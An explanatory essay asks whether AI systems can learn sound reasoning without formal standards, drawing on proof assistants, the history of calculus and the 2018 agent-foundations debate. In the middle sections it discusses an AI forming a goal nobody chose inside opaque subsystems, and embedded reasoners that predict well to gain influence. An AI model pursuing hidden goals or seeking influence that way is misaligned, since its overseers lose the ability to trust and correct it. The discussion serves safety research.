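# Can AI systems learn sound reasoning without formal standards of correctness?

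## What is the difference between reasoning well and having a standard for it?

A mathematical proof is an argument showing that a statement must be true, given some agreed starting points. People wrote good proofs for more than two thousand years before anyone defined exactly what a proof is. Isaac Newton invented the calculus in the mid to late 1660s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaac Newton* entry. He had no formal definition of proof to consult. The German logician Gottlob Frege provided one two centuries later, formalizing the notion in terms that logicians still accept, according to the encyclopedia's *Gottlob Frege* entry.

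In Book I of the *Principia*, his work on motion and gravity, Newton first proves a lemma that quantities which approach each other more closely than any given difference become ultimately equal. Stenhouse, in lecture slides for Oxford's Mathematical Institute, shows how the proof starts. If the quantities ended up unequal, with a final difference D, they could never come closer than D, which contradicts the assumption that they come closer than any given difference. The argument is good, and a student today would see the idea of a limit in it. But Newton didn't define "ultimately" exactly, and he had no list of permitted steps to show a doubter, so he relied on readers to agree that the step was fair.

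A proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, is close to the reverse case. Lean is the proof assistant mathematicians like best, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). It has a complete definition of proof, built into a component called the kernel, but hardly any mathematical ability. Its automation can fill in routine steps, but somebody has to supply the ideas. Hales worked on the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. That proof took some 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines.

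AI models now do much of the work of writing formal proofs. In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took 11 days to generate. Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs, still determined what counted as a proof. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes the same division of labor in AxiomProver, a tool from the startup Axiom. The model translates the problem into Lean and develops a proof, and a separate checker verifies each step.

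### Competence, standards and confidence

Competence means getting things right in practice, whether or not anyone can say what makes them right. Newton was competent in this sense. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1946) argues that no set of stated rules can replace competence. He imagines a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule, maxim and trick he can think of. The opponent memorizes them all but still plays badly, because he does not see which maxim fits the position or how to use it.

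Ryle's other example, which comes from a puzzle by Lewis Carroll, is a pupil who understands the premises and conclusion of an argument but cannot see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds a further truth, that if the premises hold, the conclusion holds. The pupil accepts this too and still does not see that the conclusion follows. Adding more truths of this kind does not help, however many the teacher adds. Ryle concluded that knowing a rule of inference is an ability to draw the inference, and that logicians arrive at their formulas by studying people who can already reason.

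Unlike the pupil, Lean applies the rules without fail, because its kernel checks every step, but it can't judge which steps are worth taking. Reasoning well in mathematics therefore takes at least two skills, finding a promising step and recognizing a valid one, and Frege's definition made only the second mechanical.

A pre-formal standard, such as the one Newton and his readers had, is a shared but unwritten sense of what counts as good reasoning. It is still a real standard because people use it to reject bad arguments and often agree about which ones to reject. Ryle thought that the reasons for a skilled person's success could always be stated in principle, though perhaps not in practice.

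A formal criterion is an explicit definition of correct reasoning, precise enough that someone can prove, or a machine can check, that a piece of reasoning meets it. It need not describe how the reasoner works. The 2018 essay *My take on agent foundations* argues that the criterion matters more than any particular algorithm that satisfies it, and that an opaque neural network could satisfy one too. For example, the proof checker Lean accepts a valid proof whether it came from a professor, a language model or a lucky guess.

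Even in mathematics, the criterion covers less than people tend to assume. The blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, by which a^n + b^n = c^n has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. The Lean version looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number, which makes a = b = c = 0 a counterexample. Lean would reject any purported proof of this statement, but it gives no error for the statement itself. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, notes that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, "but not whether it is the intended statement".

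Somebody has to compare the formal statement with the idea a mathematician has in mind, and that comparison relies on a pre-formal standard and can take a lot of work. Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The definitions that give its statement a meaning take up around 5,600 lines. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* reports that its author had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions for the sporadic groups, the theorem's exceptional cases. The post observes that the best evidence that the statement is the right one is that Axiom's system managed to prove it, which is a sensible inference but not one that any kernel checks.

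Sound reasoning is reasoning whose steps support its conclusion, held with confidence that matches how often such conclusions are true. This match is called calibration. For example, a forecaster is calibrated at 70% if it rains on seven in ten of the days when they give a 70% chance of rain. Logicians also use "sound" more narrowly, for a system of rules that never proves a falsehood. A soundness bug in Lean is a failure in this narrower sense.

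Calibration is easy to measure but not enough by itself. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. The opposite failure is also common. An engineer can reason carefully through each part of a plan and still be far too sure that the whole will work. A checked proof largely removes this problem, because anyone who trusts the checker and has read the statement properly can be nearly certain of the result, but most reasoning can't be checked this way.

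### Three skills that lack a definition

Abstraction is the first of three such cases. To abstract is to keep the details that matter for a purpose and leave out the rest. A subway map shows the order of the stations but not the true distances or directions between them. This makes it excellent for planning train changes, but a bad guide to whether two stops are close enough to walk between, since they may be only five minutes apart on foot. Most city dwellers know when to stop trusting the map, but few could state a rule for this that would also apply to other kinds of map, let alone to a theory in physics.

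Bounded rationality means reasoning as well as limited time, memory and computation allow. Suppose a shopper with $50 is standing in line with a full basket. The prices are printed on the packets, so the total follows from what the shopper can see, but adding it up exactly would take too long. The shopper rounds, guesses $45, and puts back the cheese to be safe. The remaining doubt is called logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one knows but would take too much time or computation to work out. Ordinary probability theory fits this kind of doubt poorly, because its ideal reasoner has already done all the sums. Sensible people have an intuitive sense of how long the shopper should keep adding before guessing.

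Counterfactual reasoning is about what would have happened if something had been different. An example is "If I had left ten minutes earlier, I would have caught the train." To judge this claim, people change the time of leaving and hold the timetable fixed. Leaving earlier might also have meant skipping breakfast or meeting the school traffic, and the claim doesn't specify which of these changes to include. People still usually agree on whether such a claim is true. They reason competently and have a pre-formal standard, but they have no formal criterion that covers the cases they handle every day.

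### Where the standards sit when a model learns

Current language models go through roughly three phases of training, which developers mix and repeat in various ways.

Imitation learning, which trains a model to reproduce examples, comes first. The model processes a large body of text, most of it written by people, and at each point assigns a probability to every word fragment that might come next. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability p of the fragment that did come next (formally, to make −log p small). Developers usually then train the model on a smaller collection of well-written answers. The objective is explicit, but it measures only how closely the model's predictions match the text. When the text contains a fallacy, the model scores as well for predicting it as it would for predicting a valid step elsewhere. Any standard of good reasoning has to come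 from the text and the choice of what to include.

In the next phase, human feedback, raters compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r. In the usual formula, the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so equal scores mean an even chance and a lead of two points means about 88%. The language model is then trained by reinforcement learning: it produces its own answers instead of copying examples, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The raters may have written guidelines, but a guideline such as "prefer the better-supported answer" is one of Ryle's maxims, which take judgment to apply. The standard in this phase is pre-formal, and the language model learns it indirectly, through a reward model trained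 to predict the raters' choices.

In the third phase, the reward comes from checking results. A reward is verifiable when a mechanical check computes it, by testing whether the answer matches the key, the program passes its tests, or the proof assistant accepts the proof. The standard here is explicit, but the checks differ greatly in how much they cover. An answer key checks only the conclusion, so a model that makes two mistakes and still reaches the right number gets the full reward. Tests cover only the cases their writer thought of. Only the proof assistant checks every step. Where developers have no mechanical check, they can use a learned verifier, a model trained to judge whether reasoning is correct. The standard is then again one that a model learned from examples, even though the verdict looks like a mark from an answer key.

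Ordinary training applies a formal criterion to the reasoning itself, rather than to its results, only when the model writes formal proofs. That criterion is in a checker outside the model, so when training ends, the model keeps the habits the checker rewarded but no longer has the checker. A mathematician can connect Lean again, but no such checker exists for the subway map, grocery basket and missed train examples.

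### Two claims from 2018

In July 2018 Alex Zhu, posting as zhukeepa, defended agent foundations, a kind of research that seeks formal theories of good reasoning and decision-making. The best-known organization doing this research is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California. An obvious objection is that developers could skip the theory and train AI systems to reason well. Zhu made two separate claims in reply.

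Zhu granted that training could produce systems that form abstractions, act sensibly with limited resources and think sensibly about counterfactuals. The no-guarantee claim is that, without a criterion, their ability to do these things gives no assurance of how well they do them. Mathematics in 2026 offers a small illustration. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) says AI has become "remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally". The paper responded to OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers that October, fewer than half of them with any Lean code. OpenAI soon retracted three, none with Lean code, because the model, though plainly competent, had made a sign error.

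The ceiling claim is that a model trained on human examples can learn only humans' pre-formal standards, meaning their rough sense of what good reasoning is. Zhu's reason was that nobody has a large collection of excellent general reasoning to train on, because people do not reason that well.

Either claim could be true without the other. Suppose a model learns from the ledgers of a thousand careless bookkeepers, each with different bad habits. Most of them are right at any given step, so a model that learns the common pattern makes fewer mistakes than any one of them, and the ceiling claim fails. The no-guarantee claim may still hold, since nobody has shown how the model will handle a kind of transaction that none of the bookkeepers encountered.

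Suppose a model reads handwritten addresses exactly as well as an experienced postal clerk, a human standard that nobody can write down. The post office draws 1,000 letters at random, compares the model's readings with where the letters really belonged, and finds no mistakes. If the true error rate were 0.3% or more, this result would occur less than one time in twenty. The post office therefore has a kind of guarantee without a definition of good reading, even though the model does not outperform the clerk. This guarantee is weaker than a proof, and it no longer holds if the letters start coming from somewhere else. How much the no-guarantee claim rules out depends on whether this statistical assurance is enough for the intended use.

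As worded, the ceiling claim covers only learning from examples, and a shortage of good examples is mainly a problem for imitation. A model rewarded for its own checked attempts can find reasoning that no person ever wrote down, and Zhu's argument from scarce examples does not apply to that case.

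## Who says formal standards are needed, and who says examples are enough?

Zhu's two claims were part of a longer argument about zero-shot reasoning, his name for the ability to reason about something entirely new and get it right the first time, with high and justified confidence. People mostly manage what he called few-shot reasoning, where they succeed after some failures. A team building a new kind of rocket, for example, fails more times before succeeding the less the rocket resembles earlier ones. Pure mathematics is an exception, because a mathematician can combine a few axioms in a way nobody has tried and still trust the result. Zhu wanted to be able to trust new plans in the real world in a similar way.

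Set out as premises and a conclusion, his argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Developers will probably build an AI system that improves its own design, with each version building a more capable one. Competition rewards this, and keeping people involved would slow it down.
2. Such a process is very unlikely to be safe unless each version can be highly confident, in advance, that its successor will keep the intended goals.
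3. Extreme care does not justify that much confidence. Reviewers have blind spots, and a plan with more parts has more places for an error to hide.
4. Training does not justify it either. A system's ability to reason does not show how well it reasons (the no-guarantee claim), and human examples can pass on only human standards (the ceiling claim).
5. A formal account of good reasoning could justify it, as formal proof does in mathematics.
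6. Therefore, formalizing good reasoning would substantially improve the odds that the first self-improving AI shares human goals, and researchers should start now.

Zhu's example for the third premise was Intel, which relied on human judgment to get its Pentium chip's arithmetic right and shipped a chip that made division errors. Intel now uses formal verification. Zhu wanted a framework in which an algorithm could check whether a line of reasoning is sound, though he did not expect a formal account to deliver certainty.

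Zhu gave about a 20% chance that formalization is necessary before anyone can build AI capable of a "pivotal act", roughly an action decisive enough to get humanity out of danger. He gave about an 85% chance that it is necessary before anyone can build a self-improving AI that is *knowably* safe. Much of the gap comes from the word "knowably", because Zhu allowed that an AI trained without any formal account might turn out safe but doubted that anyone would have good grounds for believing it. He also gave about a 70% chance that progress on formalization would help with neighboring problems, such as keeping an AI open to correction.

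Zhu thought the task was feasible because researchers had already formalized logic, computation, information and causality. Wei Dai, who has done influential work on decision theory, objected that this list gave too optimistic an impression. Zhu agreed that, at the historical rate, the rest might take at least another century.

### Testing instead of proving

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that systems rarely need proof in advance, because they can try a change, look at the results and undo it. He expected a bad change to make a system worse at its job, not to turn it into an equally competent system with different goals. One of his examples was OpenAI Five, a team of bots that played the video game Dota 2. A bug in their training penalized them for reaching level 25, and they still did well. An AI considering a change to itself could be more careful by first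 making the change in a copy and running the copy on a set of problems.

Shah granted that this would fail badly if a change drastically altered the system's behavior. Another commenter raised a harder case, a change to the part of the system that evaluates changes. Eurisko, an early program that rewrote its own rules, sometimes crippled itself, and its programmer had to notice and restart it. Shah thought a generally intelligent system would see the danger and proceed carefully, as a sensible person would with a tool for altering their own brain. The commenter thought that reasoning correctly about such changes might require a complicated theory, and that a system could start making them before it realized it needed one. They agreed that this was a large part of their dispute.

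Zhu answered that he had always imagined an AI that would act, re-evaluate and update millions or billions of times, not one that would follow a fixed plan. He wanted formal reasoning so that no update would introduce a fatal error. Shah asked why the risk should be so high without formal reasoning. He also proposed keeping people in control, with an AI that helps them do what they want and keeps learning from them.

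Much of the remaining disagreement was about speed. Zhu pictured a self-improving AI doing the equivalent of millions of years of human thinking within hours. Shah put the chance of this at about 0% for the first human-level AI. Speed matters because trial and error works only if people can see failures and have time to repair them. They would usually have that time at the speed Shah expected, but not at the speed Zhu pictured. Even at the slower speed, a system might pass its tests and fail later.

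### What MIRI wanted from a theory

MIRI's own researchers asked for less than Zhu did. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, the institute's research agenda, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argued that when mistakes could be catastrophic, even extensive testing plus a gut feeling that the system will keep working is not enough. In one experiment they cited, a search algorithm had to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. The algorithm turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. It would not have found this trick in a simulation that contained only the features that seemed relevant.

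Soares and Fallenstein wanted a precise statement of the problem a system should solve and an explanation of why that particular system will solve it. The explanation has to wait until the system exists, but theorists can work on the statement now. They used chess as an example. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, which searches a tree of all possible moves and replies. Nobody can build the full tree, so real programs take shortcuts, but the tree shows what the shortcuts approximate and why they might work.

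This case is compatible with AI becoming competent without theory. Soares and Fallenstein said that practice often comes before theory, and they worried that developers might build generally intelligent systems before anyone understood reliable reasoning. They thought that existing accounts of counterfactuals, though unsatisfactory, seemed good enough to support smarter-than-human AI. Soares said elsewhere that if building a highly capable AI did require understanding good reasoning, "I'd be less worried by a decent margin."

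Soares gave a fuller statement in a comment on Daniel Dewey's *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017), an outside assessment of the program. He wrote that advanced AI code did not have to be free of bugs or proven safe to be worth running. He expected that a seriously flawed design would most likely not work at all, and that otherwise it would probably go wrong so obviously that its developers would know not to release it. He worried about small early choices that make later repair very hard. For example, the designers of the programming language C decided in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length at the front, and that decision was still a major source of security holes decades later.

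Shah's reply weakens Soares's position less than it weakens Zhu's, because Soares also expected developers to notice most failures. He feared that a team would clearly see that its system had the wrong goals but be unable to work out, in a reasonable time, how to give it the right ones.

### Reasoning that nobody designed

Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, drew a distinction that shows where a missing theory would matter. A system does top-level reasoning by methods its designers understand. Those methods in turn produce subsystem reasoning, which by default the designers don't understand. The designers of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, understood its search through possible moves, its training by playing against itself and the procedure for adjusting its neural network. Whatever the network did to pick out promising moves, perhaps including predicting their consequences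 to some extent, was subsystem reasoning.

In Taylor's reconstruction, MIRI assumes that the first AI systems able to change the world decisively will be good at choosing actions by predicting their consequences. MIRI fears that ordinary development will not put this skill in the part of the system that designers understand, so it will appear in another subsystem, probably along with a goal that nobody chose.

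Taylor did not treat this as settled. AlphaGo's strength came mostly from its search and self-play, which its designers understood, and its search handled some logical uncertainty without a full theory of it. Later systems might do the same. She added that MIRI's focus on problems like decision theory rested mostly on intuitions that were hard to argue for explicitly.

Language model developers understand the training procedure, but the reasoning happens inside the network that training produces, so nearly all of it is subsystem reasoning in Taylor's sense. MIRI's forecast has held up well on this point. It does not follow that the network's goals are wrong, which is a separate step in the argument.

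A formal definition would not remove the problem by itself either. Solomonoff induction is a fully defined ideal of prediction that considers every hypothesis a computer could run and favors the simple ones. Some of those hypotheses contain reasoners with their own goals, which might predict well for a while in order to gain influence. Shah raised this as an objection to Zhu, arguing that the method has guarantees strong enough to use in proofs but is still open to this kind of takeover. Zhu replied that Solomonoff induction is unattainable, and that he wanted a theory of limited reasoners who are part of the world they reason about.

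### Learning to reason from humans

Dewey led technical AI safety work at the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder that had to decide how much to give MIRI. He agreed with MIRI that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfactory, and that people should worry about an advanced AI nobody could describe well enough to trust. But he knew of no case where a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system. He also found that few AI researchers supported the work, even among reviewers who seemed to understand it.

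He thought there was about a 20% chance that a mature version of MIRI's theory would significantly help researchers build safe advanced AI if they did little other safety research. Allowing for other research lowered his estimate to around 10%, which he considered the relevant figure for decisions and high enough that he wanted to fund some of the work. His section headings also give two rougher estimates, each with a question mark, of a 25% chance that the theory would apply to advanced AI at all and a 75% chance that other research would be more promising.

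The other research he had in mind was "learning to reason from humans", an idea he drew largely from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Developers would train a system to reason in ways that match human demonstrations or win human approval, instead of rewarding it for results and accepting whatever reasoning emerged. A very harmful decision would then have to result from a series of steps people endorsed. The system would also pick up rules of thumb and sanity checks that no theorist had thought to formalize.

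Dewey did not think the imitation had to be perfect. Christiano had pointed out that an AI needs only the vaguest understanding of people to guess that they would not approve of being killed. An AI that gets this much right will also tend to ask its users what they want, and can improve from there. Dewey also wanted systems to detect unfamiliar situations and respond by acting more cautiously and consulting people more often.

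He had three reservations about his own proposal. Learned rules might make it much harder to build a safe system far more capable than people. Some part of MIRI's theory, such as an account of logical uncertainty, might still be necessary for reliability. His arguments were also loose, and so little work had been done on the idea that it could have problems nobody had found.

Dewey and Zhu largely agreed that such training would pass on people's pre-formal standards. Zhu thought this was not enough, but Dewey thought it might be, because those standards include knowing when to slow down and ask. Dewey therefore accepts much of the ceiling claim but disputes its importance. Dewey's argument does not refute the no-guarantee claim, unless someone can show that the system really did learn to reason in ways people approve of.

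Wei Dai objected in the comments that Christiano's approach might look better only because fewer people had attacked it. He estimated that MIRI's approach had received at least ten times as much online discussion. Several people had looked at Christiano's ideas without writing down their criticisms, so each might have found one flaw and thought it tolerable, unaware of the flaws the others had found. Dai's own criticism was that if human overseers reject a powerful but risky way of thinking, their AI may lose out to rivals whose owners allow it.

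Christiano conceded the basic point about scrutiny, but replied that his proposal was concrete enough to write as code, which made it easier to criticize, and that many of its problems would also affect MIRI's program. Dai's objection is a good reason to distrust Dewey's 75%, but it isn't evidence that formal theory would do better, since Christiano may be right that the two approaches share their hardest problems.

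### Is reasoning like momentum or like fitness?

The participants in these exchanges assumed that there is a formal theory of good reasoning to find. In 2018 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, questioned this by comparing momentum with evolutionary fitness. Momentum has a precise equation, and physicists can prove things about it. Fitness is just as central to biology, but no biologist can write down a simple equation for the fitness of a given animal, because it depends on almost everything about the animal and its surroundings. Ngo called the view that reasoning is like momentum "realism about rationality". He suspected that reasoning is more like fitness, since human intelligence and neural networks are both messy.

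If Ngo was right, the analogy with proof fails early. Frege could define proof because it has a simple structure. General reasoning may have no simple structure to define, and if it doesn't, nobody will ever have the guarantee Zhu wanted, whatever they think of training.

Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI, replied that his own view was closer to the fitness side, but that he did not think much depended on it. Biologists can't write an equation for a zebra's fitness, but they have learned a great deal from the theory of evolution, and he wanted a similar theory for reasoning.

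Shah doubted that such a theory would be much help to people building AI. Engineers build complicated things in layers, and each layer has to be reliable enough for people working above it to ignore its details. A programmer who writes x + y in Python doesn't have to think about how the chip adds. A precise theory can support many layers, but a vague one helps only with closely related matters, as when doctors who understand evolution know not to overuse antibiotics. Shah thought MIRI's theory was at least two steps from advanced AI, because it had to inform machine learning, which in turn had to produce the AI.

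Demski answered that security experts get their confidence from an argument that rests on a few assumptions, each very likely to be true, rather than from an exact model of every attacker. Shah replied that those assumptions must be about the system people build, and that a vague theory of reasoning would not supply them. He proposed that the crux was whether a theory of rationality could be precise enough to build on in layers, and Demski agreed. This question is narrower than the one about momentum and easier to test, because a theory that precise should eventually help someone predict or repair a real system.

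In *Plausible cases for HRAD work* (2020), Issa Rice, posting as riceissa, surveyed the public debate over "highly reliable agent design" (HRAD), MIRI's name for much of this research. Rice found three arguments for giving the work top priority, each open to a different objection.

| What the theory is for | What a critic can deny |
|---|---|
| Making researchers less confused about reasoning, even if the theory stays imprecise | That an imprecise theory helps make AI safe |
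| Building an AI from the ground up on a precise theory | That a precise theory exists, or that it would help with real systems |
| Predicting the behavior of any AI, however its developers built it | That any theory could do this |

All three arguments also depend on the premise that direct work on making machine learning safe is not promising. Someone who rejects this premise can accept the rest and still side with Dewey. Rice thought that MIRI's researchers mostly held the first two positions, and Rob Bensinger of MIRI agreed that those sounded about right. In the same comments, John Wentworth said he was working toward the third and expected to succeed. Ngo placed himself in the first row, but thought that cognitive science was a better way to reach an imprecise theory than mathematics and logic.

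Vanessa Kosoy, another theorist, preferred to rank the goals by the strength of the guarantee. The best was a proof that a practical algorithm is safe. Failing that, researchers might prove an impractical algorithm safe and argue informally that a practical one is similar enough. She compared this to Q-learning, a method of learning from rewards that has been proved to converge on the right answer, and its practical descendant, deep Q-learning, which uses neural networks and had no known guarantee of this kind. Her weakest acceptable goal was enough theory to model every way a system might fail, with informal arguments that a particular design avoids them. Her second and third goals fall between the two options Zhu had contrasted, which were proof and thinking very hard without finding errors.

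### How the dispute looks in 2025 and 2026

In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) defended doing agent foundations research without experiments. He wrote that the powerful agents he wants to understand do not exist yet, and that current models do not display the phenomenon he is studying. He compared his work to Alan Turing's on computation, which probably did not depend on experiments either. A critic replied that researchers can already study two kinds of somewhat intelligent agent, people and current AI models, and questioned why anyone should trust a theory about the first dangerous AI if it does not apply to either. The critic also suspected that computation was unusual in having such a neat definition.

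The challenge is fair, and by 2025 it was harder to dismiss than in 2018 because the available models could do much more.

Christiano had asked what would happen if developers reached human-level AI without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. In *What just happened?*, an August 2026 retrospective, Richard Ngo wrote that events had vindicated this "prosaic" expectation, since developers were much closer to such AI and had made no discovery of that kind. He also thought Christiano had been right to expect slower progress toward superintelligence than MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had predicted. Zhu had put the probability of a slow transition at only about 20%, and had said that it would probably make early work on formalization unhelpful, because a stable society could work on the problem later without rushing.

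The success of prosaic methods is evidence against the view that competence requires theory, but not against Soares, who had expected capable systems to arrive without it. Ngo now works on agent foundations, despite his doubts in 2018. He wants to use a theory of intelligence to align neural networks that developers build without one, and he faults the earlier debate for treating theory mainly as a way to build AI from scratch. His idea of theory is also broader than mathematics. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he suggests that the same principles of agency apply at every scale, so evidence from economics, sociology and politics can inform technical work.

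One reader of the retrospective thought intelligence was too complicated for a theory like those in physics. Ngo replied that people could have said the same about motion before Newton, and that a subject nobody has understood yet looks the same as one that really is messy. Another reader, an early contributor to agent foundations, called it an extremely enjoyable field of mathematics and philosophy, but one with little connection to the AI systems now under development. In a separate exchange, a defender of agent foundations told a critic that the field aimed for a theory with testable predictions about current and near-future systems, and the critic asked to see some of those predictions.

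## Did mathematicians reason reliably before proof was formally defined?

Mathematics provides older and more extensive evidence on this question than AI does. For two centuries after Newton, people learned mathematics from worked examples, teachers and colleagues, without a formal definition of proof. Later mathematicians rechecked much of their work, so we can see where the earlier, unwritten standard worked and where it failed.

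### The step Berkeley attacked

A square with sides of length x illustrates Newton's method for finding a rate of change. If each side grows by a small amount o, the area grows from x² to (x + o)², or x² + 2xo + o², so the increase is 2xo + o². Dividing by o gives the increase in area per unit of increase in the side, 2x + o. When o vanishes, this leaves 2x, the derivative of x². When the side is 3, the area is growing 6 times as fast as the side.

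The philosopher George Berkeley attacked the last step in *The Analyst* (1734). The calculation divides by o, which makes sense only if o is not zero, and then drops o from 2x + o, which makes sense only if o is zero. Berkeley held that anyone who gives up an assumption must also give up whatever they derived from it, a principle he thought too plain to need proof. If o had been zero from the start, the side and the area would not have grown, and there would have been nothing to divide.

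Berkeley told mathematicians that he had "no Controversy about your Conclusions", only about how they reached them. He expected them to reply that a method with true results must be a good method. He answered that trusting a rule because it has worked before is induction, not demonstration. Zhu's no-guarantee claim is much the same complaint about trained AI systems.

Berkeley also explained how bad reasoning could keep producing right answers. His example was finding the line that touches a curve at a single point. In terms of slopes, mathematicians working on the curve y = x² start with a line through two nearby points whose x-values differ by o, which makes the slope too large by o. They then drop o, a second mistake that lowers the slope by the same amount, so the two mistakes cancel. Berkeley concluded that such results must be true because of "some other Principles", which the person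 giving the proof perhaps never knew. This fairly describes mathematicians who could get right answers without a standard for correct reasoning.

According to the Mathematical Association of America, Berkeley's attacks helped prompt Colin Maclaurin and the Bernoullis to work on firmer foundations. The lasting repair came in the nineteenth century, chiefly from Augustin-Louis Cauchy and Karl Weierstrass. In its modern form, their definition says that the derivative of f at x is the number d if, for every ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that

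|(f(x + h) − f(x))/h − d| < ε whenever 0 < |h| < δ.

For x², the fraction ((x + h)² − x²)/h simplifies to 2x + h, which differs from 2x by the size of h. Any nonzero h smaller than 0.001 in size therefore keeps the error below 0.001, and in general δ = ε works. The division is legitimate because h is never zero. There is also no need to treat h as zero at the end, because the derivative is defined as the number the fraction approaches as h approaches zero, not as the fraction's value at h = 0.

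Berkeley found a gap in Newton's reasoning about calculus, and later mathematicians closed it without changing the answer Newton had reached. They did so before Frege published his formal account of proof in 1879, so both Berkeley and those who closed the gap relied only on an unwritten standard of proof.

### Where the unwritten standard failed

Some of the early calculus was wrong. In *Theoretical mathematics*, a 1993 article on speculation in mathematics, the mathematicians Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn write that casual reasoning in the eighteenth century led to "a plague of problems" over matters such as the convergence of infinite series. For example, the sum 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … seems to equal 0 when grouped as (1 − 1) + (1 − 1) + …, but 1 when grouped as 1 + (−1 + 1) + (−1 + 1) + …. Regrouping never changes a finite sum, and people who had learned from finite sums had no agreed way to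 tell when it was safe in an infinite one.

The Italian school of algebraic geometry fared worse. Algebraic geometry studies shapes defined by polynomial equations, such as the circle defined by x² + y² = 1. Starting in the late nineteenth century, Guido Castelnuovo, Federigo Enriques, Francesco Severi and others produced celebrated work that relied heavily on geometric intuition. Jaffe and Quinn write that the school "collapsed after a generation of brilliant speculation" and that the recovery was long. In 1946 the subject was still so suspect that André Weil felt he had to defend his interest in it.

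Jaffe and Quinn think weak standards do more harm than plain mistakes, because when a whole field argues loosely, nobody knows which results are safe to build on. The faulty proof of Dehn's lemma published in 1910, about surfaces inside three-dimensional spaces, was a plain mistake. Once someone found the error, everyone knew the question was open again, and a correct proof followed in 1957.

The calculus plausibly did better than Italian algebraic geometry because its results were easier to check. Anyone could test a derivative with numbers. For example, if a square's side grows from 3 to 3.01, its area grows by 0.0601, about 6 times as much as the side. A claim about a large family of surfaces is much harder to test, so mathematicians could keep using a faulty kind of argument for longer before it produced a visibly wrong answer.

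Errors also survive in fields with strict modern standards. In 1991 Vladimir Voevodsky, who won the Fields Medal in 2002, and Mikhail Kapranov published a paper whose main theorem is false. Carlos Simpson showed in 1998 that the theorem could not be true, but he did not find the faulty step, and Voevodsky kept believing the theorem until 2013. Voevodsky's *Publications* page at the Institute for Advanced Study now carries a warning that the error is "probably" in the proof of one lemma.

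According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Univalent Foundations*, Voevodsky estimated that his work was 5% creative insight and 95% checking himself, and he found that more original ideas needed more checking later. *Voevodsky and Proof Assistants* describes his fear that research done under time pressure leaves unnoticed flaws in proofs, so he turned to proof assistants. The *Annals of Mathematics*, the most prestigious journal in the field, has accepted a proof of a result and later a proof of its opposite.

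These cases don't show how often mathematicians made errors, and mathematicians remember them partly because they are unusual. Even Jaffe and Quinn, who wrote to warn their colleagues, thought papers in the core refereed journals were nearly always sound. But the Italian geometers and Voevodsky felt sure of results that turned out to be wrong, so a mathematician's confidence was a poor guide to whether the unwritten standard was working.

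### Rigor or understanding?

Jaffe and Quinn credited this good record to rigor. In their account, mathematicians first speculate and then prove, and proof does for mathematics what experiment does for the natural sciences. They worried that theoretical physicists, who were then making brilliant mathematical guesses, would tempt mathematicians to skip the proofs. They accepted speculation but wanted authors to label it, writing "conjecture" instead of "theorem" and "predict" instead of "show", and to leave much of the credit for whoever supplied the proof.

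One of their cautionary tales was William Thurston's geometrization theorem, about the possible shapes of a large class of three-dimensional spaces. They called it a grand insight, but said that Thurston never fully published his proof and that the theorem had become a roadblock for many researchers.

Thurston (1994) described in *On proof and progress in mathematics* how he learned what a proof is. He did not really know when he started graduate school at Berkeley, and he learned by going to seminars, reading papers, talking to other students and noticing which facts people used without proof. He was suspicious at first, but when he asked about a doubtful step, someone could usually explain it or refer him to a person who could. He also learned that experts knew some published theorems to be false. He concluded that mathematical knowledge was held mainly by the community, with written documents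 in a supporting role.

In Thurston's experience, people are good at sensing where a proof might be weak but not very good at checking whether it is formally correct. He wrote that some excellent mathematicians do not know the standard formal use of "for all" and "there exists", though they all do the reasoning that those symbols express. He thought that reliability came mainly from people "thinking carefully and critically about mathematical ideas".

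His example was Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced in 1993, which experts came to believe from its high-level ideas long before anyone could check the details. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn pointed out that the details were still inconclusive in December 1993, and that the experts themselves had said only the details could settle the matter.

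The proof did have a serious gap, which Wiles and Richard Taylor closed in 1994. The experts were right about the theorem, but finding the gap took a line-by-line reading. This case favors Jaffe and Quinn, but their kind of rigor was not formal in Frege's sense. The people who checked Wiles's proof read ordinary mathematical prose and judged for themselves whether each step followed. Saunders Mac Lane, another of the respondents, wrote that mathematicians can recognize a rigorous proof "without the formal advice of the logicians" (quoted in *How Are Programs Found?*, 2016). Both camps were describing a pre-formal standard, and they disagreed about how much detail it should require.

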